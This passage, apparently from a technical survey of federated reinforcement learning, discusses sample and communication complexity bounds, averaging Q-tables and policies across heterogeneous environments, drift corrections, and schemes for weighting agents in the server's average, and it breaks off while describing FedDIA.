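| Importance averaging | 1 / (n·μ_avg·(1 − γ)⁵·ε²) |

Each state-action pair has a mean visit share, averaged over all agents, and μ_avg is the smallest of these means. The factor C measures how much the agents differ in how often they visit each pair. It is the largest ratio between one agent's share of visits to a pair and the mean share for that pair, and it lies between 1 and n.

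For example, suppose there are four state-action pairs. Agent 1 spends 49% of its steps on each of the first two and 1% on each of the others, and agent 2 does the opposite. Then μ_min is 0.01, μ_avg is 0.25 and C is 1.96. According to the 2023 bounds, equal averaging needs 49 times as many samples as importance averaging. If the agents never visited their rare pairs, μ_min would be 0 and the bound for equal averaging would be infinite.

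That bound was too pessimistic, as the example with the halving error suggests. In the journal version of the paper, Woo, Joshi and Chi (2025) replaced μ_min with μ_avg in the bound for equal averaging, so the bounds for the two rules differ only by the factor C. In the example with four pairs, the new bound implies that equal averaging needs about twice as many samples as importance averaging, instead of 49 times as many. The gap can still be large with many agents. If 20 agents each explore a different twentieth of the table, C is 20, which cancels the whole speed-up in the bound for equal averaging but not in the one for importance averaging.

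Importance averaging requires agents to send a visit count with every Q-table entry, which doubles the number of values in each message. It also doesn't carry over directly to value networks, because each parameter affects many state-action pairs and has no visit count of its own.

### How rarely agents can synchronize

Khodadadian and colleagues needed about n rounds, and Woo and colleagues' algorithm for agents with simulators needs about n/(1 − γ) when there are many agents and the target error is small. Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, proved that the minimum number of rounds for any speed-up is about 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors. With fewer rounds, the error on some problems falls no faster than about 1/√N however many agents take part, where N is the number of samples each agent draws per state-action pair. The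 result applies when agents run ordinary Q-learning between averages, with a constant learning rate or one common type of decreasing rate, and when γ is at least 5/6.

The proof uses a small problem in which one state has two identical actions. Both give a reward of 1 and usually leave the agent where it is, but sometimes they move it to a state that never gives any reward. Since the actions are equally good, any difference between their estimated values is noise, and taking the maximum favors the estimate that is too high. The agent then builds this overestimate into its next target. During local steps, the bias depends only on the agent's own noise, so adding more agents does not reduce it. A round of averaging reduces the noise and therefore the later bias, but if rounds are too rare, the bias from the local steps dominates.

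The theorem of Khodadadian and colleagues is consistent with this, even though n rounds can be fewer than 1/(1 − γ). Their bound guarantees an advantage over a single agent only when n is enormous, and then n rounds are more than enough. Policy evaluation needs far less communication because its target contains no maximum. Salgia and Chi cite earlier proofs that policy evaluation achieves a linear speed-up with a single average at the end of training.

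Salgia and Chi also designed an algorithm, Fed-DVR-Q, that needs no more rounds than the lower bound requires, up to logarithmic factors. It replaces many small local steps with a few precise ones:

1. All agents start from the same table Q̄. Each draws a large number of samples to estimate the Q-learning targets for Q̄, and the server averages these estimates into a shared reference.
2. Each agent draws a smaller batch and uses it to compute targets for both the current table Q and the old table Q̄. It adds the difference to the reference and moves its table towards the result.
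3. The server averages the agents' tables to get the new Q, and the agents repeat step 2.

Both sets of targets in step 2 come from the same samples, so most of their noise cancels as long as Q is close to Q̄. After a fixed number of repetitions, the error has halved, and the agents return to step 1 with the improved table. They also send rounded numbers, so the algorithm uses fewer bits as well as fewer communication rounds.

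The table compares the bounds for agents with simulators, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The examples use γ = 0.9, with 20 agents in the federated cases, and give sample counts in units of SA/ε².

| Algorithm | Samples per agent | Example | Rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, one agent | 1/(1 − γ)⁴ | 10,000 | none | none |
| Q-learning with variance reduction, one agent | 1/(1 − γ)³ | 1,000 | none | none |
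| Woo and colleagues | 1/(n·(1 − γ)⁵) | 5,000 | n/(1 − γ) | 200 |
| Fed-DVR-Q | 1/(n·(1 − γ)³) | 50 | 1/(1 − γ) | 10 |

By these bounds, a single agent with variance reduction needs fewer samples than each of 20 agents that average ordinary Q-learning, so improving the algorithm can help more than adding 19 agents. Fed-DVR-Q combines variance reduction with averaging across agents, and no algorithm can improve on its sample bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

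However, the omitted constants are large. For γ = 0.9, a target error of 0.03 and a learning rate of 0.5, Salgia and Chi's settings give 369 rounds instead of 10. With five agents, the first pass through step 1 alone would take more than 20 million samples per agent for each state-action pair. Their experiment with five agents used 10 million samples per agent in total, so it must have used smaller constants than the proof.

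In that experiment, on a three-state version of the hard problem, Fed-DVR-Q reached a smaller error than Woo and colleagues' algorithm with the same number of samples, and sent far fewer bits. When Salgia and Chi increased the number of agents from 5 to 25 and kept the target error at 0.03, the samples per agent fell in inverse proportion to the number of agents, and the communication per agent stayed the same. These results match the theory, but a test with three states is little evidence about large problems.

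*Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo and colleagues, 2026) extends the speed-up to agents that maximise their average reward per step, without discounting. The agents still run Q-learning with a discount factor, but raise it towards 1 during training. To estimate the best average reward to within ε, each agent needs about SA·h³/(n·ε³) samples and h/ε rounds, where h measures how much total reward depends on the starting state under the optimal policy. The number of rounds does not grow with the number of agents, but halving ε doubles it.

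With Jiao and colleagues' algorithm, each of n agents needs about SA·h⁵/(n·ε⁵) samples to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. They also list a more complicated single-agent algorithm that needs only SA·h²/ε². Their own bound is lower only if n exceeds (h/ε)³, which is a million agents for h = 10 and ε = 0.1.

### Agents that explore while they learn

Analyses that assume a simulator or a fixed policy leave out the reward an agent loses when it tries bad actions in the real world. An agent's total loss compared with the optimal policy is called its regret. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that play episodes of H steps and all follow the server's current policy. After T steps per agent, their total regret is about √(n·H²·S·A·T). Each agent's share is 1/√n of the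 regret it would have learning alone, so each of 16 agents loses a quarter as much reward. The n agents also reach the same average loss per step as a lone agent after 1/n as many steps each.

The agents in this algorithm communicate less often as training goes on. Let N be the number of times the agents had together visited a given combination of state, action and time step before the current round. The round ends when any one agent has visited that combination N/(n·H·(H + 1)) times during the round, rounded down but at least once. With 10 agents and episodes of 5 steps, the divisor is 300. An agent can then end the round with one visit to a combination that had 300 earlier visits, but needs 100 visits to one that had 30,000. Because rounds grow longer, total communication grows only with the logarithm of T.

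At the end of a round, each agent sends the server, for each state-action pair it visited, the number of visits and the sum of the estimated values of the states that followed. For each pair, the server adds up the agents' sums and divides by their total number of visits, so every visit counts equally in the average, whichever agent made it.

The regret bound holds only after an initial period of about n·S·A·H¹⁰ steps. For 10 agents (n), 10 states (S), 2 actions (A) and episodes of 10 steps (H), this is about 2 trillion steps, compared with 40 quadrillion for the best earlier algorithm of this kind. Both numbers are far beyond any realistic training run, so the theorem does not show that agents benefit early on. But in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, their algorithm consistently had the lowest regret of those compared.

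Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026) achieve logarithmic communication without a table in *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. Earlier algorithms for cooperating agents in this setting shared raw trajectories, so their communication grew in proportion to the number of episodes. In their algorithm, Fed-LSVI, each agent instead sends a d × d matrix summarising the features it has encountered and a vector relating these features to the rewards and next-state values it observed. The agents synchronize only when they have gathered enough new information according to this matrix. The total regret over T episodes per agent is about √(n·d³·H⁴·T), which matches the best known bound for agents that share their trajectories.

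A synchronization in Fed-LSVI consists of H exchanges, one for each time step of the episode, starting with the last. The targets for each time step depend on the values for the next one, so the server has to update the later values before the agents can compute the earlier targets. If the agents sent everything at once, they would be using outdated values, and the resulting bias could invalidate the regret guarantee. The exchanges require a lot of communication when there are many features. With 1,000 features and episodes of 10 steps, each agent sends about 10 million numbers per synchronization.

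## What policy does averaging produce when environments differ?

Averaging removes noise and leaves the optimal policy unchanged if all agents face the same environment. If their environments differ, the averaged Q-table converges to the optimal values of an environment that may differ from every agent's. The greedy policy for that table can be much worse than the best policy the agents could share.

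For example, two agents start in a state s, where they receive no reward. In environment A, action L moves the agent to a state G that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and action R leaves it in s. In environment B, R moves the agent to G and L leaves it in s. With γ = 0.9, arriving in G is worth 10, so an agent that moves there in its first step has a return of 0.9·10 = 9. In either environment, an agent that picks L or R with equal probability at each step has value V = 0.9·(½·10 + ½·V), so V ≈ 8.18.

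| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Always R | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| L or R with equal probability | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| L first, then R if still in s | 9 | 8.1 | 8.55 |
| Each agent's own best policy | 9 | 9 | 9 |

### The imaginary environment

*Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities. In its algorithm, QAvg, each agent makes K Q-learning updates to its own table, and the server then replaces all the tables with their mean. The agents use exact expectations over next states, so the analysis has no sampling noise.

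With K = 1, all agents hold the same table Q at the start of every step. Agent i's target for a state s and an action a is

R(s,a) + γ Σ Pᵢ(s'|s,a) · max Q(s',a')

where the sum runs over next states s'. The maximum is the same for every agent, so the mean of the targets is

R(s,a) + γ Σ P̄(s'|s,a) · max Q(s',a'), with P̄ = (1/n) Σ Pᵢ

This is the ordinary Q-learning target for a single environment whose transition probabilities are the mean of the real ones. Jin and colleagues call this averaged environment the imaginary environment. Each step in it is equivalent to picking one of the n real environments at random and sampling the next state from that environment's transition probabilities.

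In the example, L and R both lead to G with probability ½ in the imaginary environment. Every policy is therefore worth 8.18 there, and QAvg assigns 8.18 to both actions. A greedy agent that always picks the same action earns only 4.5 on average, because an agent in the imaginary environment gets a new chance to reach G at every step, while an agent in B that keeps choosing L stays in s forever.

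An agent that broke the tie at random on every visit would get a return of 8.18, but a small change in reward is enough to break the tie permanently. If L in A led to a separate state that gave a reward of 1.01 per step, L's value in the table would be 0.045 higher than R's, every greedy agent would choose L, and the mean return would again be about 4.5.

For K > 1, Jin and colleagues prove that QAvg still converges to the optimal Q-table of the imaginary environment if the learning rate falls as 2/((1 − γ)(t + K)). After t steps, the largest error in any entry is at most

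16γK / ((1 − γ)³(t + K))

For γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, this bound requires about 144,000 steps with K = 1 and 1.4 million with K = 10. Both take about 144,000 rounds, so by this bound local steps save no communication.

The falling learning rate matters. With a constant rate, drift during the local steps changes where the table settles. This is the value that both actions receive in the example with a learning rate of 0.1:

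| Local steps per round | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Q-value of L and of R | 8.18 | 8.30 | 8.39 | 8.48 | 8.54 | 8.55 |

The last column describes agents that train alone and average their tables once. Agent A ends up with 9 for L and 8.1 for R, because choosing R wastes one step, and agent B's values are reversed. The mean, 8.55, is what the agents would earn on average if they tried one action and then acted optimally for their own environment, so it equals the return of the policy in the first table that tries L and then switches to R. The greedy policy for the averaged table does not switch, so it still earns 4.5.

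### Is the imaginary value a lower bound?

Jin and colleagues' Lemma 1 is false. It states that a policy's true mean value is never below its value in the imaginary environment, which would make QAvg's values cautious estimates. But always choosing L has a true mean value of 4.5 and an imaginary value of 8.18.

The proof writes a policy's value as the sum of γᵏPᵏR over all k, where the matrix P holds the transition probabilities under the policy and Pᵏ gives the probabilities k steps ahead. Its error is to assume that the mean of the agents' matrices Pᵏ is at least as large, in every entry, as the k-th power of their mean matrix. For example, after two steps of always choosing L, the agent in A has reached G with probability 1 and the agent in B with probability 0, so the mean is 0.5, but the probability in the imaginary environment is 0.75. Each row of both matrices adds up to 1, so if one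 entry is larger, another in the same row must be smaller. The assumed inequality can therefore hold in every entry only if the two matrices are equal.

The value in the imaginary environment can be too high or too low, depending on where the rewards are. If s gave a reward of 1 per step and G gave none, always choosing L would have an average value of 5.5 across the real environments but only 1.82 in the imaginary one.

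Lemma 2 holds and does not rely on this step. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true mean value and the imaginary value differ by at most γκ₁/(1 − γ)². Here κ₁ is the sum over all agents of the distance between each agent's transition probabilities and the mean probabilities, taken at the state and policy where this sum is largest. Applying the lemma twice shows that QAvg's limiting policy is at most 2γκ₁/(1 − γ)² worse than the best common policy that depends only on the current state.

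This guarantee is weak unless the environments are nearly identical. In the example, κ₁ is 2, so Lemma 2 bounds the difference at 180, although no value exceeds 10. Even if each of ten agents had only 1% of its probability in a different place from the mean, κ₁ could reach 0.2 and the bound would be 18. The proof still works if the sum of the agents' largest distances is replaced by their mean, which lowers this bound to 1.8.

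QAvg's convergence theorem does not use Lemma 1 either, so the algorithm still reaches the optimal table of the imaginary environment. But the claim that the table's values are safe underestimates does not hold.

### Averaging policies instead of values

Jin and colleagues' second algorithm, PAvg, averages policies. Each agent keeps a table of action probabilities, moves it along the gradient of its own expected return, and adjusts the result so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1. After K such steps, the server averages the tables.

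The mean of these gradients is the gradient of the mean return, so PAvg aims at the quantity the agents care about. If p is the probability of choosing L in the example, the mean return is

J(p) = ½ · 9p/(0.1 + 0.9p) + ½ · 9(1 − p)/(0.1 + 0.9(1 − p))

This is largest at p = ½. Close to p = 1, the slopes of the returns are 0.9 for agent A and −90 for agent B, so raising p further would increase A's return slightly and reduce B's much more. The averaged gradient therefore moves the policy back towards p = ½, and PAvg finds the policy that earns 8.18.

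The theorem for PAvg is much weaker than this result. It guarantees only that, after T steps, the best policy so far falls short of the best common policy by at most c·(κ₂ + 1/√T), where κ₂ measures how far the agents' gradients can be from their mean. In the example, κ₂ is above 40, which makes the bound too large to guarantee anything.

Jin and colleagues also prove that the best common policy can depend on where the agents start, which never happens in a single environment. Suppose both agents start in another state, from which the agent in A moves to s and the agent in B moves elsewhere and never reaches s. Only the choice made by the agent in A now matters in s, so the best common policy is to always choose L there.

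Jin and colleagues tested both algorithms with five agents on a small grid. Each agent had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff, and wind strength differed between agents. The table shows the mean return across the agents' environments at the end of training. The two PAvg columns are for different ways of keeping the probabilities valid.

| Local steps per round | QAvg | PAvg with softmax | PAvg with projection |
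|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129.55 | 126.92 | 122.08 |
| 4 | 129.55 | 129.65 | 124.94 |
| 8 | 129.55 | 129.62 | 126.03 |
| 16 | 129.55 | 129.54 | 125.64 |
| Agents never communicate | 129.12 | 127.01 | 90.92 |

As the theorem predicts, the number of local steps did not affect what QAvg converged to. QAvg also did about as well as the better version of PAvg. The wind makes some moves riskier, but all agents have the same goal, so one deterministic policy suits them all fairly well. Averaging Q-tables from agents that had never communicated lowered performance by only 0.3%.

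Jin and colleagues tested averaging with neural networks by varying the length of the pole in CartPole and making similar changes to three other control tasks. The averaged networks had a higher mean return across all agents' environments than networks that agents trained alone. They also did better in 20 new environments of the same kind.

### Why the best common policy may need chance or memory

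A single environment always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026), in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments*, prove that this is not always true when several environments share one policy.

The paper's proof that randomness can help uses almost the same example as above, with a reward of 10 instead of 1. Any deterministic policy earns 45 on average and a random one earns 81.8. The paper gives 73.6 for the random policy because of an error in the sum, but the conclusion is the same. Random choice helps because it prevents either agent from repeating the wrong action forever.

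A policy with memory can do even better. If an agent tries L and is still in s, it must be in environment B, so it should switch to R. This policy earns 8.55 and only requires storing whether the agent has tried L. In Labbi and colleagues' proof, the two agents reach the same state at different times and need different actions there, so a policy that also depends on time can treat them differently. Labbi and colleagues consider policies that depend on the whole history too complex to use in practice and recommend random policies that depend only on the current state.

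None of this happens if the environments differ only in their rewards. With fixed transition probabilities, a policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its mean value over all agents equals its value in one environment with the mean rewards. Suppose L leads to one final state and R to another in both environments, and A gives a reward of 1 per step only in the first state, and B only in the second. Every policy then earns 4.5 on average. The averaged Q-table also predicts 4.5, and breaking the tie either way does no harm.

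A network can avoid the compromise if its input indicates which environment it is in. Jin and colleagues gave each agent a short private vector, which the agent learned and fed into the shared network along with the state. In the two-environment example, such a network could choose L in A and R in B and earn 9 in both. In their control tasks, agents with private vectors did better in their own environments than agents with one common policy. Learning only a new vector was enough to adapt to a new environment, and it worked better than also retraining the network.

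Agents can also keep learning values but use a policy that changes gradually as those values change. In *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (Mangold, Berthier and Moulines, 2025), agents estimate the Q-values of the current shared policy with several local steps, and the server averages the estimates. The new policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β controls how strongly the policy favors the highest value. If L and R have equal values, this policy chooses each half the time and has a mean return of 8.18. If L's value in the table is higher by 0.045, as in the variant with the reward of 1.01, the policy with β = 10 chooses L 61% of the time and has a mean return of 8.16. With β = 100, it chooses L 99% of the time and the mean return falls to 4.99.

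### How close policy gradients get to the optimum

Labbi and colleagues also prove a guarantee on the quality of the policy that agents reach when they average the parameters of stochastic policies after several local gradient steps. Earlier results for heterogeneous agents guaranteed only that the gradient of the mean return, J, would become small, which does not by itself mean that the policy is good.

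The proof starts from a known property of a single agent i. If its gradient is small, its return Jᵢ must be close to its own optimum Jᵢ*. The mean return J does not have this property in general, so the proof applies it to each agent separately. If no agent's gradient differs from the mean gradient by more than ζ, then

Jᵢ* − Jᵢ(θ) ≤ ‖∇Jᵢ(θ)‖/√(2μ) ≤ (‖∇J(θ)‖ + ζ)/√(2μ)

where μ is small if the policy rarely chooses the agent's best actions. Training makes ‖∇J(θ)‖ small but does not affect ζ. What remains is a heterogeneity floor of about ζ/√μ, an error that the theorem still allows after any amount of training. Above the floor, the agents need about 1/ε rounds to get within ε of the optimum, and each needs about 1/(n·ε³) episodes, so there is a linear speed-up.

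Part of this floor arises because the theorem compares the common policy with the mean of the agents' individual optima, which is 9 in the two-environment example. The best common policy that depends only on the current state earns 8.18, so no algorithm that learns such a policy could reduce the gap below 0.82.

The floor in the theorem is far higher than that. According to Labbi and colleagues, ζ can be as large as about ε_P/(1 − γ)³ + ε_r/(1 − γ)², where ε_P and ε_r are the largest differences between two agents' transition probabilities and rewards. Even with μ = 1, γ = 0.9 and identical rewards, the floor is lower than 10, the highest possible return, only if ε_P is below about 0.01, and in the example ε_P is 2.

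The theorem also assumes that μ never gets close to 0 during training. A second version of the algorithm removes this assumption by rewarding the policy for staying random and having the server raise any action probability that becomes too small. The bound on its number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), but the constants are very large. With the discount factor, five-state environment and randomness bonus from Labbi and colleagues' experiments, the bound has more than 500,000 digits.

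Both versions learned quickly when Labbi and colleagues tested them with 2, 10 and 50 agents on randomly generated problems and a nine-cell grid. Training took fewer rounds with more agents, both in identical environments and when 30% of each agent's transition probabilities were its own. They then added two states that gave a reward of 1 per step, and two types of agents that needed opposite actions to reach them. On average over four runs, both versions learned better policies than federated Q-learning on these problems.

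This last test closely resembles the example in which every deterministic policy fails, so it provides little evidence of how often such conflicts occur. Labbi and colleagues did not compare the methods in the milder setting. On Jin and colleagues' windy grid, where the agents' interests mostly agreed, averaging Q-tables and averaging softmax policies worked about equally well.

### How local steps slow Q-learning down

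QAvg's theorem assumes exact transition probabilities. Wang, Yang and Su (2024), in *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, analyse agents that have to sample, using simulators as in Woo and colleagues' simplest setting. After T steps with a constant learning rate η, the largest error in the averaged table is, apart from a logarithmic factor in the last term, at most

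1/(1 − γ)² · [ 4·exp(−½√((1 − γ)ηT)) + 14γ²·η(K − 1)κ + 16·√(η/n) ]

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the last is sampling noise, which shrinks as agents are added. The middle term arises because agents take local steps in different environments. It vanishes if K = 1 or κ = 0, where κ is the largest distance between one agent's transition probabilities and the mean. Adding agents does not reduce it.

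The dominant term depends on n(K − 1). If this product is below about 1/(κ·ε·(1 − γ)²), each agent needs SA/(n·(1 − γ)⁵·ε²) samples to reach an error of ε, the same number as if the environments were identical. With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 2,000, which 20 agents reach at about 100 local steps per round. Above the threshold, each agent needs about κ·SA·K/((1 − γ)³·ε) samples. That number grows with K and does not depend on n, so adding agents no longer gives a linear speed-up.

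Wang and colleagues also prove that some slowdown is unavoidable. Their example has two states and one action. Half of the agents always stay in their current state, and the other half switch states at every step. With K ≥ 2 and any constant learning rate, the error after a long run of T steps is at least of order K/((1 − γ)T), because a small learning rate leaves too much of the initial error and a large one leaves too much drift. The proof does not cover learning rates that fall during training, although QAvg's upper bound for a falling rate contains the same factor of K/t.

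Wang and colleagues conclude that taking K local steps eventually requires K times as many samples. However, the agents in their example move deterministically, so there is no sampling noise. With n agents and T steps, the error from noise falls as 1/√(nT), more slowly than the K/T error from local steps. Ignoring constants, noise becomes the larger source of error once T exceeds nK², which is 32,000 steps for 20 agents taking 40 local steps. Local steps therefore do the most damage early in training or when there is little noise.

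Their experiment shows this damage in twenty agents that learned in different 5 × 5 mazes with γ = 0.99. The paper formally defines κ as the largest single difference, which cannot exceed 1, so the reported value of 1.2 must be a sum of absolute differences. With constant learning rates from 0.05 to 0.9, the error fell quickly from about 100, then rose and levelled off, at a higher value when the agents took more local steps. The error did not rebound when the mazes were identical.

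A learning rate of about 0.007 avoided the rebound but left an error of 24 after 20,000 steps. Starting at 0.05 and switching to 0.007 at step 5,550, just as the error began to rise, reduced the final error to 2.75. Wang and colleagues needed the correct Q-table to find this moment, and they leave estimating it without the table to future work.

All these errors are distances from the optimal Q-table of the imaginary environment. In the example with actions L and R, a greedy agent using a table with no error still gets a mean return of 4.5.

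### What drift corrections can and cannot remove

Agents can take many local steps without drifting towards their own optima if they remember where the group was heading. Zhu, Heath and Mitra (2024), in *Towards Fast Rates for Federated and Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea in an algorithm called Fast-FedPG. Let θ be the parameters the server last sent, θᵢ agent i's current parameters, gᵢ the agent's estimate of its policy gradient, and ḡ the mean of all agents' estimates. Each local step is

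θᵢ ← θᵢ + η·[ gᵢ(θᵢ) − gᵢ(θ) + ḡ(θ) ]

The agent follows the group's gradient from the start of the round and adds only the change in its own gradient since then. At a joint optimum, ḡ(θ) is zero and θᵢ equals θ, so the agent does not move. In the earlier example with two quadratic losses, averaging with ten local steps settled at 0.60, but with this correction it settles at the joint optimum of 0.75. The correction requires a second exchange in every round, because the agents must send their gradients at the new θ and receive the mean before starting their local steps.

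Zhu and colleagues prove that Fast-FedPG reaches the best common policy if the agents differ only in their rewards and if, in the environment with the mean rewards, any policy with a small gradient is nearly optimal. With n agents, K local steps and T rounds, the remaining error is about 1/(nKT), which is a linear speed-up in the number of agents. Heterogeneity adds no error floor because Zhu and colleagues measure the distance to the best common policy, whereas Labbi and colleagues measure the distance to the agents' individual optima.

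If the transition probabilities differ too, Zhu and colleagues guarantee only that the gradient of the mean return becomes small. Its average squared size falls as 1/√(nKT), provided there are at least n³K³ rounds, which is 8 million for 20 agents with ten local steps. In *Momentum for the Win* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), each agent smooths its local steps with momentum, a running average of past gradients. According to Zhu and colleagues, this method also avoids a heterogeneity floor and improves the rate to 1/(nKT)^(2/3), but its guarantee also covers only the size of the gradient.

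A policy can have a small gradient and still perform poorly. In the two-environment example, a softmax policy that chooses L with a probability of 99.99% has a squared gradient norm of only about 0.00004, because the action probabilities of a softmax policy barely change with its parameters when it is almost certain. Its mean return is 4.50, compared with 8.18 for the random policy. Removing drift does not help the agents leave a region with such small gradients faster.

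*SCAFFLSA* (Mangold, Samsonov and colleagues, 2024) is the corresponding method for policy evaluation. It stores corrections, called control variates, for how each agent's updates differ from the mean, much like the terms gᵢ(θ) and ḡ(θ) in Fast-FedPG. Plain averaging can reach any precision with suitable settings, but the corrections let agents train locally for longer and so communicate less, while preserving the linear speed-up.

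Even with more precise averaging, the agents reach the values at which their mean update is zero, and these need not be the policy's mean values across the environments. Suppose the two agents evaluate the policy of always choosing L and sample all states equally often. Their mean update for s is 0.9·(½·10 + ½·V(s)) − V(s), which is zero at V(s) = 8.18, even without any drift. The policy earns 9 in one environment and nothing in the other, so its mean value is 4.5.

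## Should every agent count equally?

When agents' environments differ, the weights in the server's average determine which agents' returns the shared policy favors. Instead of weighting all agents equally, some systems give more weight to those with more data or higher returns, and others to those with lower returns. Most of these rules rely on numbers that the agents report, so an agent can gain influence by reporting false ones.

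### Weights choose the objective

Suppose the server multiplies each agent's update gᵢ by a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If gᵢ is the gradient of agent i's expected return Jᵢ, then

Σ wᵢ·gᵢ = ∇( Σ wᵢ·Jᵢ )

so the server maximises the weighted mean return. Equal weights give the mean return over agents, which is the usual goal in federated reinforcement learning and the one Jin and colleagues measure. The data-size weights of McMahan and colleagues give the mean over samples. A max-min objective instead maximises the return of the worst-off agent.

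For example, suppose agent 1 has 80% of the samples, agents 2 and 3 have 10% each, and there are three possible policies:

| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Mean over agents | Mean over samples | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 | **8.2** | 0 |
| Y | 5 | 9 | 1 | **5.0** | 5.0 | 1 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4** |

Equal weights lead to Y, data-size weights to X and max-min to Z.

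If all agents face the same environment, the weights affect only the noise in the combined update, and weighting by data size reduces it the most. Weighting by data size is harder to justify when environments differ. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, describe an expensive phone whose users are mostly technical and a cheaper one whose users mostly are not. If most of the training data come from the expensive phone, the model will suit technical users, even if most of its eventual users are not technical. A phone's participation in training also depends on whether it is charging and online. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) likewise treats the right weights as unknown and possibly different from each source's share of the samples.

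The case for weighting agents by data size is even weaker in reinforcement learning, because an agent can produce more samples just by running longer. Its sample count may reflect its processor's speed more than its environment's importance. *Fed-GRPO* (2026), a method for training language models, ignores data size and gives more weight to agents whose rewards vary more.

Agents that take more local steps also get more effective weight in the average. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves this for quadratic losses with equal curvature. Suppose two agents have their optima at 0 and 1, and the server weights them equally. If they take 10 and 30 small local steps per round, the average settles at 0.75 instead of 0.5, as if the second agent had three times the weight. The server can correct this by dividing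 each agent's update by the number of steps that agent took before averaging.

In McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, each device makes the same number of passes over its data, so a device with more data takes proportionally more local steps. The server then also weights each device's model by its data size. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a device with ten times as much data therefore gets about 100 times the weight when steps are small. Averaging the models equally would give it about ten times the weight, so each sample would count about equally.

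### Putting the worst-off agent first

When the agents' weights are unknown, Mohri and colleagues minimise the loss under the least favorable weights. If any weights are possible, the least favorable ones put all the weight on the agent with the highest loss, so the objective becomes minimising the highest loss of any agent (a minimax objective).

With this objective, a random policy can be better than any deterministic one even if agents differ only in their rewards. With the mean return, as Labbi and colleagues prove, it cannot. An example from Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, shows the difference. They study one agent with several goals, but each goal can equally stand for an agent. There is one state, and three actions give the two agents rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

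| Policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Mean | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Always action 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Action 1 or 2 with equal probability | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Park and colleagues show that the best max-min return equals the best weighted mean return under the least favorable weights, here ½ each. These weights alone are not enough to find the max-min policy, because a greedy policy that uses them always picks action 1 or always picks action 2, which leaves one of the two agents with nothing. Park and colleagues therefore add a bonus for randomness. With a coefficient of 0.1, the policy picks actions 1 and 2 with probability 49.8% each. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a wider family of fairness objectives.

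Max-min also loses much of the benefit of averaging, because an update from one agent alone is as noisy as if there were no other agents. When several agents have similar returns, noise can change which one looks worst from round to round, and training may then oscillate, according to *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026).

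*FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) proposes an update that harms none of the participating agents. The server rescales all gradients to the same length and chooses the weights that make their weighted average as short as possible. If this average is not zero, a small enough step along it improves every participant's objective. If it is zero, the server stops.

This rule can leave the policy at a poor compromise. In the earlier example where one environment rewards action L and the other R, the two agents' gradients always point in opposite directions, so they cancel and the policy never changes. If it started by choosing L 99% of the time, the mean return would stay at 4.9, although choosing at random would give 8.18.

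### The case for weighting by performance

If all agents face equally difficult environments, an agent with a higher return has probably found better parameters, so it seems sensible to give it more weight. *From Static to Adaptive Defense* (2025) does this for a simulated drone swarm, with weights proportional to each drone's recent average return.

Haider and Mason (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination*, found some support for weighting agents by their return. They simulated five farms that charge and discharge batteries and share a power line with limited capacity. Over five seeds, the mean reward was −50.71 (standard deviation 16.36) with equal weights and −27.75 (standard deviation 22.53) with weights based on return. With that much variation, the difference may be partly chance. A rule that also reduced the weight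 of farms contributing to overloads reached −16.06, the only improvement over equal weights that Haider and Mason claim is statistically significant.

The farms in this test all had the same pattern of demand, apart from random fluctuations, so differences in their returns came from policy and luck, not from how difficult their environments were. If some environments are easier than others, a high return may only mean that an agent has an easy task.

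An agent in an easy environment soon masters it, and its updates then contain little new information. But its return stays high, so weighting updates by return gives it more influence than it gives agents that still have much to learn. Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) call this the plateau problem in *Beyond Easy Clients*.

### How FedDIA weights agents

Tun and colleagues' rule, FedDIA, gives more weight to agents that improved during the round, especially if the shared policy did badly in their environment. A round has six steps:

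1. Each agent i tests the shared policy in its own environment and records the average return, rᵢ(before).
2. It trains locally, tests its new policy and records rᵢ(after). It sends both returns to the server with its new parameters.
3. The server computes the improvement Δᵢ = rᵢ(after) − rᵢ(before) and replaces negative values with 0.
4. It rescales the improvements so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The result is Iᵢ.
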